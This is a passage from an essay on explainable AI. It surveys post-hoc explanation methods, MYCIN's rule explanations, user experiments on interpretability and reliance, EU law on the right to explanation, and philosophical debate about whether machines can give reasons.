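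Fleisher anticipates some of this, noting that scientists often have no access to a system except through their models, and that they judge the models by how well they predict. Explanations of machines should meet the same standard. It is easier to apply to machines than in biology, because we can run the scorer again with two years at the address and see that the score is 1, not 2. So Fleisher is right that a simplified explanation can be a real one, but we have to establish this for each use. He concedes that successful uses may be rare at present, partly because the methods often disagree.

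The applicant usually can't run the bank's scorer, and the bank may have reasons to offer an explanation that makes it look good. Researchers have shown that a dishonest provider can manipulate many of these methods. An outside auditor could collect decisions and explanations from many customers and check them for consistency, but Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024) prove in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* that such a check can require a large number of queries.

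### From the inputs to what the machine has learned

Suppose an attribution method correctly highlights one corner of a medical scan. A doctor now knows where the network's evidence came from, but not whether the network responds to a tumour or to a label that the hospital printed there. Gim makes this point generally in the 2026 conference paper *Explaining What Machine Learning Learns through Explainable AI*, using Boge's distinction between how a network adjusts to data and what it has learned from them. Gim argues that many methods make the computation more visible but leave what the network has learned largely unresolved. Trust based on explanation therefore requires access to the learned structures that produce the output, not just predictive reliability.

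The credit scorer supports this. A list of three attributions, one for each input, would not reveal that h2 penalises owing a lot after a recent move, because the penalty depends on a combination of inputs. Someone could discover the penalty by running the scorer on many combinations of debt and years, or by reading the formula. For a large network, they would need to study its internal parts.

Scientists often also want to use an explanation of a machine to learn about the world. Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, argue that this step fails even if the machine is perfectly reliable and the explanation perfectly faithful. Reliability measures how well the machine's predictions match what happens, and faithfulness measures how well the explanation matches the machine. Neither measures whether the machine reaches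 its predictions in the same way the world produces the outcomes. An economist at the bank with an accurate scorer and a flawless account of h2 would still face Sullivan's link uncertainty about whether moving house causes people to default. Oh and Jin say the same of accounts of a network's internal circuits, which are more detailed but still describe only the network.

Such an explanation can suggest a hypothesis, which the economist could test with other evidence, for example by comparing people who moved for different reasons. The refused applicant doesn't need this further evidence, because they asked about the bank's decision, and h2 lowered their score whether or not moving house is related to repaying a loan.

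## Do explanations help the people who receive them?

A readable machine avoids many of the problems of post-hoc methods, but people who can read how it works may still lack the explanation they need. MYCIN, one of the best-known programs of the 1970s, is a good test of this. It was developed at Stanford University and advised doctors on serious infections such as meningitis. MYCIN did not learn its rules; its makers wrote them with the help of medical experts. Anyone could read the rules.

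Doctors could also question MYCIN during a consultation, as Scott, Clancey and colleagues describe in *Methods for Generating Explanations*. If the program prompted the doctor to enter whether a patient had caught an infection in hospital, the doctor could type WHY. MYCIN then displayed the question it was working on, the rule it was trying to apply, and the facts it had already established, such as that the bacteria were rod-shaped. Typing WHY again showed the larger goal behind that question. Typing HOW showed which rules or earlier answers had established a fact.

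### What MYCIN's rules left out

William Clancey joined the project in 1975 and later tried to use MYCIN's rules to teach medical students. He was puzzled from the start by a rule against prescribing the antibiotic tetracycline to children under eight. In *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System"* (Clancey, 1993), he recalls that he knew what all the words meant but couldn't understand why the rule was correct. Nothing in MYCIN recorded the reason, which is that the drug settles in growing bones and permanently blackens the teeth.

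In *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, an edited version of a 1983 article, Clancey found other gaps. Some rules checked that a patient was over 17 before considering alcoholism, but nothing in the program recorded the reason, which is that children are rarely alcoholics. Sometimes there was no medical reason to record. MYCIN tried the rules for a given goal in numerical order, so it might ask about alcoholism before steroids simply because rule 535 comes before rule 543. That explanation is true but useless to a student learning to diagnose meningitis.

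The tetracycline rule explains why MYCIN avoided the drug, so Clancey's finding doesn't refute the view that a program's mechanism explains its behaviour. But the student wants to know why avoiding the drug is good medicine, and that depends on facts about bones and teeth that the program never used. MYCIN's designers had wanted its explanations to educate inexperienced users, and a complete and accurate display of the rules was not enough to do that.

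More detail would not necessarily have solved the problem, since someone could extend the explanation of the tetracycline rule down to the theory of chemical bonds. Clancey thought that an explanation satisfies people when it reaches something they already understand, and most students already understand why patients don't want black teeth. The familiar idea doesn't have to be true. Medical students had long remembered that low glucose in the spinal fluid suggests a bacterial infection by imagining the bacteria eating the glucose. Biologists had discredited this story, but it still helped students remember the sign.

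By 1993 Clancey had come to think that whether a system is a "glass box" depends on how its design relates to the practices of a community, not on the system alone. If he could have started again, he would have challenged students to find real cases where MYCIN failed and explain why. This would have tested whether they understood the program, since a student may recite its rules without understanding it.

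### Readable prices and unreadable prices

Researchers have since tested whether a readable model helps people in practice. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* by Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues (2021) reports the best-known experiments, four studies with 3,800 people in total. In the first, 1,250 people estimated the prices of New York apartments, most of them with help from a model. Some used a model based on two facts about each apartment, and others used one based on eight. Half of each group could see the formula, while the other half saw only the price it produced. The researchers built the models to give matching prices for almost all the apartments, so any difference in people's behaviour had to come from the presentation.

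Participants first guessed the model's prediction. The table shows how far those guesses were from the prediction on average, and how far the participants' own final estimates were from the real prices.

| What people saw | Error in guessing the model's price | Error in estimating the real price |
|---|---|---|
| Formula with two facts | $132,000 | $233,000 |
| Formula with eight facts | $261,000 | $248,000 |
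| No formula, two facts | $206,000 | $232,000 |
| No formula, eight facts | $239,000 | $234,000 |
| No model | – | $331,000 |

The short formula made the model much easier to predict. The long one did not help, and people who saw it did worst. People's own estimates improved a good deal when they had any model, but seeing how the model worked did not improve them further.

The last apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms in 726 square feet. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, so its price was far too high. The formula showed this $350,000 figure, yet people who could see the formula stayed closer to the model's price than people who couldn't. A second experiment, with 750 new participants and prices typical of the whole United States, gave the same result.

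The disadvantage of readable models depended on the procedure, so these experiments don't show that readability makes people careless. In the third experiment, participants wrote down their own estimate before they saw the model, and the disadvantage did not appear. In the fourth it returned, except among people who received a message that the apartment was unusual. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that the formula gave people too much to look at, so they overlooked the unusual number of bathrooms. If so, the remedy is to direct people's attention better rather than hide the formula.

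### Deciding when to trust the machine

The results of a single set of experiments may depend on the choice of task. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It measured differences in standard deviations so that results from different tests could be compared. People working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than the better of the person or the AI alone. Whether the AI gave an explanation made no significant difference.

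This last result is weaker evidence than it may seem, because the experiments with explanations differed from the others in many ways, and it doesn't show that explanations never help. How good people were at the task on their own was a better predictor of success. In one set of experiments, people detected fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy and the AI with 73%, but together they reached only 69%. In classifying pictures of birds, people scored 81% and the AI 73%, and together they reached 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to overrule the machine.

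*Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) helps explain why the results vary by reanalysing two earlier experiments. In one, people tried to spot deceptive texts, and all three kinds of explanation reliably improved their decisions. In the other, people judged whether a text expressed a positive or negative opinion, and explanations helped very little. The paper attributes the difference to how much information about the right answer the explanations added to people's own judgement and the AI's prediction. In the second experiment they added little, because people can usually tell for themselves whether a review is favourable. The paper sensibly recommends first testing people without explanations to find out what they miss, then choosing explanations that provide it.

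Language models can now write fluent arguments for almost any prediction, so they may persuade people to accept wrong ones. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) tested explanations of varying persuasiveness and found no meaningful improvement in people's average accuracy, or in how well their confidence matched it. People followed the AI more often when given explanations, but the increase was at least as large for wrong predictions as for correct ones, so the explanations did not help them decide when to believe it.

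*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) shows people the AI's prediction and its explanation at separate stages, so researchers can tell which one changed a person's decision. It concludes that the best kind of support depends on the task, and warns against judging support only by how much people trust it.

People and machines can also do well together without any explanation. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses of about 2,100 realistic written cases. Combining diagnoses from people and AI models was more accurate than using either alone, because people and models made different mistakes, which tended to cancel out. A hospital could benefit from this even if none of its doctors understood the models.

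### Reading too much into an explanation

A loan applicant whose bank has already decided wants to know what the machine would do if something changed. Peter Hase and Mohit Bansal tested this kind of understanding in *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020) by asking people to predict a model's outputs before and after seeing explanations. Of the five methods they tried, LIME helped people predict new cases when the data were in tables, and a method based on similar examples helped them predict the effect of changing a case. People's ratings of the explanations did not indicate which ones had helped.

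Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026), in *Explanation Navigator*, found a reason why people may overestimate how much they have understood. They trained a small network on credit data and presented its output as a score for applicants seeking a higher credit-card limit. Nine people with no training in machine learning then saw three kinds of explanation: feature attribution, a counterfactual explanation, and a set of curves, each showing how the applicant's score would change if one input varied and the others stayed the same.

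The nine participants generally understood what each explanation showed. When the researchers asked about something it didn't show, the participants rarely pointed this out and instead worked out an answer from their own assumptions. Four took an input's negative attribution as a sign of which way to change it, an inference that Bilodeau and colleagues proved unreliable. Seven assumed that the inputs in the counterfactual were the most important to the original score. All nine judged importance from the shape or steepness of the curves, although a steep curve shows the effect of changing an input rather than how much its present value contributed.

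Giving people all three explanations at once did not solve the problem. Many chose a favourite and either ignored the others or used them to confirm what they already thought. A chatbot that answered each question with a suitable explanation often failed too, because it never explained why people's earlier inference was wrong.

Xuan and colleagues therefore built a chatbot that first tells users what the current explanation cannot show and then offers one that can. They tested it online with 316 people, who each saw either attributions or curves. For six of the ten test questions, the correct reply was "cannot tell from this explanation" because the explanation did not contain the answer. The table gives the percentage of these six questions that people answered correctly.

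| Help before the test | Attributions | Curves |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation and a brief note | 28.7 | 16.4 |
| Chatbot that points out what the explanation cannot show | 49.7 | 34.3 |
| Chatbot that also offers a suitable explanation | 65.7 | 60.6 |

The improvement is large, especially since nobody could use the chatbot during the test. People who had used the full version also did better on the questions that the explanation did answer, where "cannot tell" was wrong, so the chatbot did not simply teach them to give that reply more often. With attributions, for example, their accuracy on these questions rose from 67.6% to 80.4%. More serious limitations are that the test came immediately afterwards and that the people with a chatbot had spent about six minutes longer on the study. Even with this help, they missed more than a third of the questions that had no answer.

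The bank's applicant could easily make the same mistakes. If the bank says that lower debts would have led to approval, the applicant may conclude that income hardly matters, even though a higher income would also have led to approval.

### What European law requires

Courts have to decide what counts as an explanation even though researchers have not agreed on it. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them. The EU's Court of Justice interpreted this phrase in February 2025, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22).

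A mobile phone company in Austria refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found that she was not creditworthy enough. She asked how the agency had reached this result. The Court held that she was entitled to a concise, intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles the agency had actually applied to her data. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not be enough, the Court reasoned, because people need an explanation they can understand in order to challenge the decision.

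The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell the customer to what extent different personal data would have led to a different result. This is close to a counterfactual explanation. The bank could do this by telling applicant (4, 3, 1) which debts or income would have got the loan approved.

The ruling also prevents a company from withholding information merely by calling it a trade secret. The company must give the information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the company's interests against the customer's and may still keep some of it from the customer.

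The Court's standard combines two views of explanation. The customer's needs determine the explanation's form and level of detail, while the words "actually applied" rule out a plausible story about a procedure the agency never used. The standard is less demanding about justification, since a customer could learn exactly which change in their information would have produced a contract and still not know whether the agency had a good reason to treat that information as a sign of risk.

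Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, goes somewhat further. It covers significant decisions that an organisation bases on the output of certain high-risk systems, including most systems that assess people's creditworthiness. Someone who believes such a decision has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights can demand a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The article applies only where other EU law does not already provide this right. Unlike the GDPR's rules on automated decisions, it can cover a decision that a bank employee makes with a machine's help.

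The Act's original timetable made Article 86 applicable from August 2, 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the main rules on high-risk systems, including those that define which systems are high-risk, until December 2027 at the latest. The proposal did not postpone Article 86 itself. If the other rules were postponed, it would be doubtful whether a refused applicant could rely on the article before the definition applied.

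### Can a machine give the reasons people want?

In *Explanation and the Right to Explanation* (2023), the philosopher Elanor Taylor doubts that laws like these can deliver what people want from them. Taylor says the reason to want explanations is that they make decisions more transparent, which helps people check that a decision was fair, pursue their own goals, and notice when a system is harming society. Taylor argues that an explanation must at least identify something that made a difference to the decision to serve these purposes.

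Knowing what made the difference to a decision is often not enough. Suppose a bank refuses someone a mortgage because they have no long record of loans. The applicant may reasonably ask why that should matter. A long record might be evidence that someone handles credit responsibly, or it might matter only because wealthy people tend to have one, in which case the bank would be reinforcing an existing inequality. To judge whether the refusal was fair, the applicant needs to know the reason for using the record, but Taylor thinks it may not even make sense to ask a machine for its reasons.

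Taylor raises two other difficulties. People may be unable to find out what made the difference in a very complicated system, and a right to such explanations would require banks, hospitals and governments to reveal far more than anyone has demanded of a human bank manager. A right is justified only if its benefits outweigh this burden. Taylor therefore recommends judging automated decisions by their outcomes. If a system consistently favours the rich, that is reason enough to act, however it works.

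The difficulty of finding what made the difference in a single decision seems overstated, since a company can rerun even a very large machine with different inputs. Explanations do burden companies, but part of that burden is the loss of secrecy, which courts can order them to give up.

The problem about reasons is much harder to solve. MYCIN's rules didn't include the reason children should not take tetracycline, but a doctor could supply it, because it was known in medicine before anyone wrote the rule. If training gives a weight to loan records, there may be no such reason to find. The bank can explain why it chose the data and the error measure. It can also investigate whether loan records are evidence of responsibility or only of wealth. If it hasn't investigated this, the only justification it can give the applicant is the machine's past accuracy.

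Judging outcomes is a good way to find out that a system treats a group unfairly, but it helps individuals less. An applicant who learns that the bank lends equally to rich and poor still doesn't know what to change before applying again. Taylor admits that it is unclear how well judging outcomes can serve all the purposes of explanation.

Others think explanations are owed to the public as well as to the person affected. Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, argues that when people use these systems to govern others, reasonably competent members of the community must be able to tell whether that power is legitimate. For Lazar, an explanation must enable its audience to reach a justified understanding, not merely to feel that they understand.

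*Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (Abiri, 2026) accepts that explaining every decision may not be feasible. Organisations could instead publish stable principles for their systems, send short letters giving reasons for important decisions, and let people ask for a second look. These proposals are useful, and a second look would help even an applicant who couldn't follow the explanation. But Abiri is concerned with whether people regard a system's power as rightful, and cites evidence that they accept even unfavourable decisions more readily when they receive intelligible reasons. The experiments with persuasive explanations suggest that such reasons may also lead people to accept wrong decisions.

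### Which view the evidence favours

The evidence best supports the view that an explanation answers a particular person's question, provided that the answer is also true of the machine. Explanations helped people detect deceptive texts when the explanations supplied something those people lacked, and Xuan's chatbot worked by comparing what people wanted to know with the information the explanation could provide. But people's ratings in Hase and Bansal's experiments showed that satisfaction is a poor guide to whether an explanation helps.

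The view that opacity is the obstacle fits the evidence less well. Showing people how a model worked helped them predict it when it had two inputs, but showing them all eight numbers in a longer formula did not. Students learning from MYCIN could read the whole system and still lacked the reasons they needed. These results are weaker evidence against the view that a model's mechanism explains its behaviour, because that view concerns what makes an explanation correct, not whether it is useful.

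The emphasis on reliability also has some support, because people looking for fake reviews would have done better to follow the machine every time, with or without an explanation. The view that goals and reasons explain a machine's behaviour is harder to assess, because these experiments did not test it directly. Clancey and Taylor make a good case that people want reasons, but a language model can produce persuasive reasons for a wrong answer.

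Most of this evidence comes from people making quick judgements about apartments, reviews or imaginary borrowers, with little at stake. The experiments also provide little evidence about engineers, who may use an explanation for weeks to repair a machine. None of the experiments followed real applicants after a bank refused them a loan, to see whether an explanation helped them win an appeal or get the next loan.
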